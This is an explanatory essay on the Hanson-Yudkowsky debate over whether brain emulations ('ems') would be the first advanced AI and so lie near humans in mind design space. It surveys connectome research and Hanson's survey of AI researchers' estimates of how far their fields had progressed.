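# Brain Emulation and the Forecast That the First Advanced AI Would Be Close to Human

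## The dispute over where the first AI would lie among possible minds

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of making an artificial mind without first working out how minds work. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a computer model that reproduces its behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson calls the result an em. From 1994 on, he argued that ems might well arrive before anyone programmed a machine with human-level intelligence, in which case the first advanced AI would start out as a copy of a human mind.

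Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead expected de novo AI, meaning AI that people write or train as new software, and he saw no reason to think its mind would resemble ours. He and Hanson debated this and other questions on a blog in November and December 2008, and MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Their main dispute was about "foom", in which one AI project grows from weak to dominant within weeks, mostly by improving itself. They had an underlying disagreement about where the first AI would lie among all possible minds.

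### A map of possible minds

People kept asking Yudkowsky what AIs would be like. In his June 2008 blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he called this a trick question. He thought the term "AI" was about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck, because humans form a natural class by sharing one brain architecture, while AIs need not share any. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, since people and petunias at least have the enzyme ATP synthase in common.

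Yudkowsky then described a diagram of mind design space, the imagined set of all possible minds, with similar designs close together. All humans fit into one tiny dot, the human region, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much in design. An ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than us but are still people in some sense we would recognise. A larger volume around the ellipse holds posthuman minds, which are whatever the transhumans might grow into. The rest of the space holds minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman.

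According to the calculation that accompanied the diagram, about two to the trillionth power minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a number some 300 billion digits long. A claim about all minds therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that one should avoid saying that all minds do something, or that none do. He was warning against generalising, not yet making a forecast. He added that one should ask what a mind does because of its particular makeup.

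Readers objected at once. Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought the enzyme irrelevant because it is a building block, like the word "the", which appears in every English document without making Hamlet a close relative of a restaurant menu. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky believed that human origins could produce all possible AIs. The second comment goes deeper because it concerns which possible minds anyone could create from our starting point.

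The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) treats the space of minds as a space of programs that exhibit intelligence. He puts ems, or uploads in the older term, in the same class as software that people design or evolve. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both accept this, since a faithful em is a point in mind design space that lies inside the human region.

### The antiprediction

In December, Yudkowsky (2008) moved from mapping possible minds to forecasting where the first AI would lie among them. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* describes a news item about a new Australian lottery, in which a man in the street was asked for his odds of winning. He answered "fifty-fifty", since either he would win or he wouldn't. He was using the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every alternative when nothing favours one over another, but he applied it to the two outcomes "win" and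 "not win" instead of to the millions of possible combinations of balls. "You won't win" therefore sounds to him like a bold claim that needs proof, although it is close to what someone who knows nothing about the draw should say.

Yudkowsky called such a statement an antiprediction. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around his writing, defines this as a confident statement that sounds startling but is close to the maximum-entropy prior, the probability distribution that assumes least. His example was aliens, who on television have five fingers and a sense of humour. Saying "they won't have a sense of humour" seems to require specific knowledge about aliens, but in his view it only places them outside a very thin slice of the possible minds.

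The same reasoning extends easily to AI. Human minds occupy a tiny region of the possible minds, so a non-human mind is the default guess, and anyone who expects a human-like one has to explain why. In that post Yudkowsky applied the method to aliens and to the speed of a foom, but not to the character of AI minds. A day earlier, though, he had described the challenge of his profession as breaking loose from the "tiny human dot" that has always confined our imaginations. By 2010 the idea had become a premise in the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, had worked with Yudkowsky's institute and tried to reconstruct why people there feared advanced AI. His essay appeared on the site of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The first premise on his list was that a mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly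 to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, but he rejected the conclusion because he doubted the other premises, including that human values are fragile and that a sudden takeoff is likely.

The antiprediction has weaknesses even if we ignore how people make AIs. A commenter on the December post, apparently Carl Shulman, who also wrote guest posts for the debate, objected that useful traits will turn up in many different minds, and that humans probably have many of them. Rhyme, for example, helps any creature whose memory lets one word call up others that sound like it, though it looks like a human quirk. Another reader answered that even among minds that could plausibly evolve, only a small share would gain anything from humour, since a solitary mind has no use for jokes. That is a fair reply about humour, but the first commenter's objection looks stronger for traits such as planning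 or curiosity.

The dispute also depends on the choice of scale. Yudkowsky argued that any AI that fooms will probably do so in under 10^15 sequential computing steps or over 10^19, because the range between is narrow. At two billion steps a second, that means less than a week or more than a century. But the range is narrow only if one spreads probability evenly over powers of ten. If one spreads it evenly over years, up to the age of the universe, "less than a week" becomes nearly impossible. Yudkowsky admitted that his argument was a naive version of the story. The size of the human region in mind design space likewise depends on which features one counts and how finely. One reader doubted that laying out such a space reveals anything about real possibilities, since drawing the axes does not show which combinations of atoms would work.

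### Hanson's forecast

According to the jacket of *The Age of Em*, Hanson has nine years' experience of AI research at Lockheed and NASA, and master's degrees in physics and philosophy. His first long treatment of brain emulation, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), appeared in the magazine Extropy. In it, he argues that if designing intelligence from scratch is among the hardest tasks people have ever faced, computers as powerful as the brain may exist well before anyone can program them to think, and copying a brain could produce machine intelligence first. He thought this scenario "rather likely".

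Hanson repeated the forecast in June 2008, the month of Yudkowsky's post on mind design space. In his article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to set aside the attempt to understand the mind and simply copy the brain. In the blog debate that opened that November, he wrote that people might become ems within the next century, and that AIs of another kind could come later, when someone moved the accumulated content of minds (skills, habits, facts) into new architectures. So he expected stranger minds eventually, but he claimed that ems would come first and that the later minds would be made from the content of existing ones.

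The two debated again at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson added a further post in 2014, according to a short history on LessWrong. His book about an em society, *The Age of Em*, came out in June 2016, and a longer paperback followed two years later. The central forecast hardly changed over more than two decades. The publisher's summary of the book on EconPapers describes the em as a robot brain that is "recognizably human" and puts cheap ems "within perhaps a century".

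### A random draw and a copy

In December 2008, Hanson replied to the argument from vastness by jokingly comparing himself to the woman in the Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how big the universe is. He conceded that evolution is a poor designer and that substantial improvements on the brain's architecture probably exist. But according to his debate book with Yudkowsky, he did not think this showed how quickly people could find them.

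The size of a region in mind design space determines the odds that a randomly drawn mind would fall there, but a forecaster needs to know how people will make minds. Size is enough to predict the lottery because the machine was built to make every combination equally likely, and nobody builds minds that way. Aliens are a better case for Yudkowsky, since they would have evolved without any contact with us. An AI has human makers, who work with the brains, books and tools they already have.

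As a toy example, suppose that 900 yes/no features describe a mind completely, and that a mind is human-like if it matches a certain human on at least 880 of them. There are 2^900 possible minds, or about 8 × 10^270. Roughly 4 × 10^40 of them are human-like, or about one in 2 × 10^230. A mind drawn at random matches on about 450 features on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The threshold of 880 is nearly 29 standard deviations above that average.

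If the mind is instead made by copying the human, with a 1% chance of error on each feature, the copy matches on about 891 of the 900 features. It misses the human region only if more than 20 features are wrong. The chance of landing in that region therefore rises from practically zero to 99.96%, even though the space and the region are the same size as before.

Let p be the probability that the first advanced AI is such a copy, and suppose for the moment that the only alternative is a random draw. Then

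P(human-like) ≈ 0.9996 × p + (5 × 10^-231) × (1 − p) ≈ p.

The probability p that the first advanced AI will be a brain emulation depends on engineering and economics, not on the size of the human region. Yudkowsky's side can fairly answer that a high p still needs evidence. Setting p high merely because emulations are easy to picture would be what LessWrong readers call "privileging the hypothesis", which means focusing on a small part of the possibilities without evidence that favours it. Hanson therefore needs reasons to think that copying will succeed, and will do so before other approaches. He offered some, and they have to be judged on their merits, however small the human region is.

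The toy model's main weakness is its assumption that there are only two routes, and relaxing it matters for both sides. A copy with a 5% error rate matches on about 855 features and lies outside the human region, so a forecast of human-like ems requires accurate copies as well as early ones. If designers instead reproduce 600 of the features exactly and leave the other 300 to chance, their product matches on about 750. It is not human-like by the test, but it is also 20 standard deviations away from a typical random mind, so treating it as a random mind would lead to serious errors.

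The AI researcher Karpathy describes something like this middle case in *The space of minds* (2025). He also starts from a large space in which animal intelligence is a single point or a little cloud, but he places minds by the pressures that shaped them. Animals were shaped by the need to survive and reproduce in a dangerous world, while language models are shaped first by imitating human text, then by rewards for completed tasks and the approval of users. He calls such models humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence, though a muddled one, because they are built up from human artifacts.

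### Four senses of "near human"

Part of the dispute comes from the word "near", which has at least four meanings. A mind is near to us in origin if much of it derives from human beings, most directly by copying a brain. It is near in its internal workings if its parts and their organisation resemble those of a brain. It is near in behaviour if it does what a person would do in the same situation, and near in values if it wants what people want. Yudkowsky's diagram maps designs, so it mostly concerns internal workings. His humour example is at least partly about behaviour, and the premise that Goertzel reconstructed is about values. The AI in Hanson's forecast is near in origin by definition, but he has to argue that it would be near in the other senses.

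None of the four guarantees another. Hanson expected that brain models that were not quite good enough, for example because they got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Such a model would come directly from a human brain and work largely like one, but it would behave like almost no human. Values can drift even when the copy is good and its brain works as ours does. When Yudkowsky pressed Hanson during the debate for an example of a change in values that he foresaw, Hanson suggested ems who are only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them live on.

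An AI could also have human values without working like a human brain. The "Friendly AI" that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build was to take its values from what humanity would want on reflection, while its workings owed little to the brain. Minds that want quite different things can also behave similarly. As an economist, Hanson held that thoroughly selfish creatures can keep their agreements as long as institutions leave cheaters worse off. A selfish trading partner might be hard to tell from an honest one until those institutions failed.

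In the toy case, a mind can differ from its human on 20 of 900 features and still count as human-like. If those 20 features determine what the person cared about, the human-like mind wants something different.

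## Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's forecast depends on a workable way to copy a brain. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the steps. The Roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007, attended by Hanson and specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which reproduces what a system does by any means, from emulation, which does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write in the diarist's style and express the diarist's views, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most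 likely make one up. An emulation would contain the trace of that memory, or could report that there was none.

### From tissue to a running model

The work starts with a dead brain, because the scan destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals so its fine structure stays in place, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less. Most people at the Oxford workshop thought a scan would need to resolve points of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

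Software then lines up the images, corrects distortions and follows each cell from slice to slice to build a three-dimensional map of every neuron and the synapses, or junctions, between them. The software can mistakenly split a cell or merge two, so people proofread the result.

To turn a tracing into something that runs, engineers still have to identify each cell's type and estimate its properties, such as how much input makes it fire and how strongly each synapse acts on the next cell. For each type, they also need a mathematical model that calculates a cell's state a moment later from its present state and inputs. Neuroscientists get these models by measuring living cells, usually in other brains. The finished emulation consists of the models and a very large database of parts, and a computer applies the models over and over to update each cell's state.

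The brain model also needs a body and surroundings, either robotic or virtual, because a brain without input or feedback would not behave normally. Sandberg and Bostrom thought these would be comparatively easy to provide. They estimated that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, far fewer than they expected the brain itself to need, and that a cruder one would be enough for testing. They added that a new em might need time to learn to use its body.

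### How much detail to copy

The Roadmap lists eleven levels at which one could model a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would have to go down to the states or locations of protein complexes. For a human brain running at normal speed, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated these requirements:

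| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^7 | 10^26 |
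| 10 | Every single molecule | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

At level 4, 10^15 connections at 8 bytes each take up 8,000 terabytes. At level 5, 10^15 compartments (short stretches of a cell), each needing a thousand operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, require 10^22 operations a second. The processing figure for level 4 appears to be a mistake, because 10^15 connections with ten operations per update and a thousand updates a second require 10^19 operations a second. The discrepancy matters little, because processing still grows at least a thousandfold from level 4 to level 5, while memory hardly changes.

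Hardware is less of an obstacle than it was in 2008, at least for simple neuron models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top graphics chip can calculate that fast, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory. They conclude that memory and the speed of the links between chips now limit large simulations more than processing power does.

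Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Whole-brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, the finer events stop mattering individually. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a program's logic without tracking the currents in the circuits, but turbulent fluids don't, since predicting their large eddies requires modelling the small ones. If brains also lack scale separation at every practical level of detail, whole-brain emulation will not work.

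### An old program on a new machine

Hanson compares brain emulation to porting old software. Suppose a company depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete computer, and everyone who understood the program has left. The company could study the code until someone understands it, then write a replacement. It could also write an emulator, which is software that makes a new computer carry out the old one's basic instructions, and run the old program on it unchanged. The emulator's author has to know exactly what each instruction does but doesn't need to know what the program is for or why it works.

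In a brain, the cell types and their signalling rules correspond to the old machine, and the arrangement of cells and synapses in one person's head corresponds to the program. Hanson proposes learning the machine thoroughly and copying the program without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds from knowing why it is organised that way. They thought it entirely possible to learn every component and interaction without discovering how these produce intelligence.

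The analogy is weakest where it assumes a clear boundary between machine and program. A computer's designers keep the two separate and write a manual for the instruction set. The brain evolved without any need for such a separation or manual, and learning physically alters its cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that emulation requires some understanding of function, because researchers have to recognise which data matter and know what to test.

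Yudkowsky disliked this approach. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post from December 2008, he recalls a man who suggested building AI with neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. When Yudkowsky objected, the man proposed scanning a brain and duplicating it neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. He said you need the concept of lift, which explains how something unlike a bird can fly.

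He listed brain duplication with four other schemes: matching the brain's computing power and running the best neural network on it, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the Internet, typing in enough common-sense facts, and evolving AI on a gigantic computer. In his view, they all let people believe that they can build AI without finding out how intelligence works. He compared them to alchemy, which was tedious and confusing until chemists gained insight, after which much became easy. He also worried about safety, because someone who does not know why their AI works cannot predict that it will do anything good.

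Yudkowsky nevertheless granted that duplicating a brain, like evolving an AI, "will eventually work" if people pursue it long enough with enough resources. He objected to the habits of thought that such plans encourage. Hanson replied in the comments that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. He said that anyone who counts on insights should ask how often they arrive and how many AI would take, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anybody is likely to find them in reasonable time.

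The concession is enough to support Hanson's case for feasibility, because a copy would run whether or not there is an elegant theory of intelligence to discover. The worry about safety applies less to ems than to the other schemes on the list, because an em is a copy of a particular person. People who know an accountant can make a good guess about how a copy of her will treat her colleagues, even though nobody could derive this from theory. But the guess is only as good as the copy, and judging the copy requires knowing which differences between two brains matter. Engineers testing their work would therefore still need some of the understanding that Hanson hoped to avoid.

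### From flies to mice

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. When the Roadmap appeared, the standard example was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) later mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, with the two still joined. They first released the map in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. When the map was published in September 2026, it contained 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and was the largest whole-brain connectome to date, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

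Seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. Even so, only 40.1% of the synaptic connections that the software detected have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the missing proofread neurons are on the receiving side. The map is "complete" in the sense that it includes essentially every neuron the researchers could trace, though many of the finest branches are still unattached.

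*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a running model of 127,400 neurons built from the FlyWire map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which is the same for the entire brain and is the model's only free parameter. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of 100.

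The researchers then activated 106 cell types one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, though guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

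This is good evidence for one part of Hanson's view, since wiring, predicted neurotransmitters and one tuned number were enough to forecast what real cells do. But the team chose feeding because biologists already knew that circuit well and could check the answers. The model is also far from an emulation. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues require a "minimal brain emulation" to have an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting neuromodulators. No simulation of any animal in their survey scored highly on every dimension they rated.

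Some people have claimed much more. In early March 2026 a co-founder of the company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly, and its chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation. Neuroscientists asked how the brain model controlled the body when it appeared to have no spinal cord, as *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* recounts. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Hanson advises Eon too, and he reposted Hayworth's comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

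The male connectome prompted another wave of videos in September, in which fly brains appeared to play computer games and steer robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the videos whose source he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, the behavior came mainly from a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome.

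A complete map of a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The male fly map has more neurons in about a twelfth of the volume. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain. By the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, people had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

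The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would still cost $200–300 million, and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Newer tracing software makes far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it brings the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. The images of a human brain alone would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

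### What a wiring map leaves out

Research on the worm C. elegans shows that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, but the best models still reproduce only specific behaviours. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's small neurons. By 2025 researchers could record from roughly half of those neurons at once, but nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution.

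Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells and the contacts between them, but little of their chemistry. Mineault points out that a count of synapses does not give the strength or delay of each one, or the electrical properties of the neurons they join. Also mostly missing are receptors, ion channels, and the rules by which connections change with experience. Researchers disagree about how much else an emulation would need, such as hormones or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

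Shiu and colleagues found one of these gaps in a cell type called Usnea, which strongly affects whether living flies extend their proboscis but made no difference in the model. The wiring diagram included the cells and their connections but didn't show how they worked. The team suspected that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. When they suppressed, only in Usnea cells, a gene needed to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

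Recording a brain in action would supply much of the missing information, but nobody can record most of the neurons in a living human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. Researchers emulating a person would therefore have to infer what each cell does from its structure and chemistry. The Roadmap listed a demonstration of such inference among its milestones, and in 2025 the problem was still unsolved. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the results to larger brains. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it can also label particular proteins.

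Flies may also be an easier test than mammals. Their brains vary little from one animal to the next, and Mineault notes that wiring accounts for much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in mammalian cortex. Synapse counts good enough for a feeding reflex could miss much of what a person has learned.

### What a copy keeps

If engineers overcame all this, the em would start inside the human region in every sense of "near". Its origin is a particular person, and its internal workings match that person's brain down to the level the engineers chose to model. Its behaviour follows from those workings, provided its body and surroundings are close enough to what the brain is used to. Its values are copied with the rest of the brain, so nobody has to find or define whatever makes someone love their children or hate cheats. The em would not match its original moment by moment, since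 brains are noisy and probably chaotic, but Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it stay within the range one would expect of the original.

A flawed copy loses these kinds of nearness in different ways. Human origin is the most robust. Where a scan lacks some value, engineers would probably fill in a typical one from other brains. With enough such gaps, the em would descend more from people in general than from the person who was scanned, but it would still be human in origin. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success allows for this by placing an emulation that behaves like a generic member of the species one step below an emulation of an individual.

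An emulation's internal workings can be wrong without anyone noticing, especially if engineers fill gaps in the model by training it until it behaves correctly. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. A reviewer's comment published with the paper describes it as mainly an answer to Eon's claims. The same problem applies to human ems, because the more of an em's behaviour comes from training, the less anyone can tell from that behaviour whether the copying worked.

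Behaviour may be sensitive to small errors. The Roadmap cites an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. Errors would also tend to come in groups, because if a scan missed one neuromodulator, everything that depends on it would be wrong in every copy. The toy calculation with 900 features left this out by giving each feature an independent 1% chance of a mistake.

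Damage to values would be the hardest to detect. Relatives could find out in an afternoon whether an em remembers its childhood and tells the same jokes, but might need years to learn whether it still cares about them as much or honors a promise that has become hard to keep. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before the scan and checking whether its emulation retains the trained responses. A human version of that test would check an em's memory but not its values.

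## Why emulation was expected before other human-level AI

Ems would be the first human-level AI only if someone succeeded in copying a brain before anyone wrote or trained software that could do the same work. Hanson thought cheap ems were perhaps a century away, so his forecast depended on ordinary AI research taking longer. He expected it to take several centuries, based mainly on asking AI researchers how much progress they had made.

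### Asking researchers how far they had come

In August 2012 Hanson went to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. He was most impressed by a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson called this good work on a very hard problem and guessed that, in the areas he knew best, AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

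Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers he met at talks, workshops and private events. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because people looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. The table shows some of them, and its last column gives the time each subfield would still need at a constant pace.

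| Researcher | Subfield | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
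| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster | 180 |

A subfield that covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years needs 20/f years in total at that rate, including the 20 already passed. The typical answers of 5% and 10% therefore give totals of 400 and 200 years. In 2012 Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. In *The Age of Em* he wrote that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries, and that a machine with broad abilities would probably take longer because it depends on most subfields.

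AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) puts the median of his answers at 372 years from 2020. This matches an answer, given in 2012, of 5% progress over the previous 20 years. At that rate, the full distance would take 400 years, of which 28 had passed by 2020.

Hanson writes in his summary of the book that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, leaving a substantial period in which em workers are in demand. His survey supports this only at the slower of its two typical rates of progress, which are 5% and 10% of the distance to human level every 20 years. Ems that arrived a century after the book would come 124 years after 1992, the starting point of the first answers. By then, AI would have covered 31% of the distance at the slower rate and 62% at the faster one.

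### How long ems would keep their lead

Some readers accepted that ems would come first but expected other AI to follow within hours, because em researchers would quickly develop it. Hanson answered them in a blog post about the diminishing returns to adding researchers. He also wrote that his figure of a century was not essential, and that ems would still come first even if they took many centuries. The survey does not support this last claim, since AI would come first if it took three centuries and ems took five.

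To estimate how long the lead would last, Hanson counted doublings of the economy instead of years. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of AI research correspond to 20 doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. An em economy might double every month and complete them in ten months. But Hanson expected typical ems to run fast enough to have a career of a century or more during each doubling, so they would live through at least a thousand years of their own history before other AI caught up.

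Hanson's critics imagined a million em researchers, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher and running a million times as fast. If the field has had only a thousand average researchers at a time, the ems would work a hundred billion times faster than the field has, and would do three centuries of research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that an em running at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much as an ordinary one, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for such a team. He added that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that research progress, where people have measured it, grows more like the square root of the number of researchers.

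The argument from cost is the stronger of these. A speed-up of about 316,000 times, the square root of a hundred billion, would still shrink three centuries of research to about eight hours. Hanson also accepted that studying em brains in detail might help AI programmers, but he estimated the gain at less than a factor of two and expected slower improvement in hardware to offset it. All these calculations start from his survey's figure of two to four centuries, so they fail if that figure is wrong.

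### What the percentages measured

Only about 15 people answered, and they were people Hanson happened to meet, as Open Philanthropy pointed out in a 2016 review of such surveys. In the same year AI Impacts put much the same question to machine-learning researchers and obtained 107 usable answers, with very different results:

| Who answered | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
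| Hanson's respondents | About 15 | 372 |
| All 2016 respondents | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in their subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson suggested that his estimates were longer because he had asked only people with 20 years' experience. The 2016 answers partly support this, though only eight respondents had been in their subfield that long. AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, which would make veterans' estimates more reliable. Alternatively, progress may have sped up recently, and veterans may be averaging it with many slow years, so their estimates would be too long if the faster pace lasts.

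The researchers also probably weren't measuring the same thing. Faltings and Kautz both thought that constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, had reached human level two decades earlier. Rossi, an expert in the closely related area of constraint reasoning, thought her field had moved 10% of the way to human level and was slowing down. In the 2016 survey, people who named machine learning as a whole implied a shorter wait (32 years) than people who named a narrower subfield (44 years), even though human-level machine learning should include human-level performance in its subfields.

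Hanson defended his question in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Researchers asked directly when human-level AI will arrive tend to say 40 or 50 years. He noted that their estimates are perhaps twice as long when they are asked when most people will lose their jobs, even though computers that could do everything more cheaply would soon be doing it. He thought this was because people trust simple theories when they think about distant, abstract matters, but see the difficulties when they think about particular problems. Someone who has struggled with the same problems for 20 years knows which of them remain unsolved.

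That is a good reason to trust veterans about which problems remain, but not about how many of them a single new method would remove. Hanson thought methods that remove many problems at once were rare. He pointed to the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, where even the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement, and he expected AI to advance in many small steps too. He conceded in the interview that past experience would not be relevant if "the regime would change", meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field.

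### A straight line through exponential growth

AI progress was already changing when Hanson began his survey. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the boom in deep learning. None of Hanson's respondents that year had noticed any acceleration. Between 2014 and 2016 four respondents reported it, including Kautz for language and Jeff Legault for robotics, who both dated it to the previous five years, while two others thought progress was slowing. The later answers were some evidence of acceleration, but simply dividing 20 years by a percentage ignores it.

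The division also treats every 20-year period alike, though researchers had far more computing power at the end of each one than at the beginning. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20, so a researcher who reported 5% progress was reporting 5% per thousandfold increase. Over 372 years, the same growth multiplies computing power by about 10^56. The language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, so a model at the end of Hanson's schedule would take about 10^79.

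In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one reader quotes Bostrom's estimate that re-running the evolution of nervous systems on a computer would take between 3 × 10^37 and 3 × 10^47 operations. Hanson's schedule would thus give AI researchers more than 10^31 times the computing that blind evolution needed to produce human intelligence. Hanson himself held that better hardware drives most software innovation, so he could not dismiss this advantage by supposing that computing power contributes little to progress.

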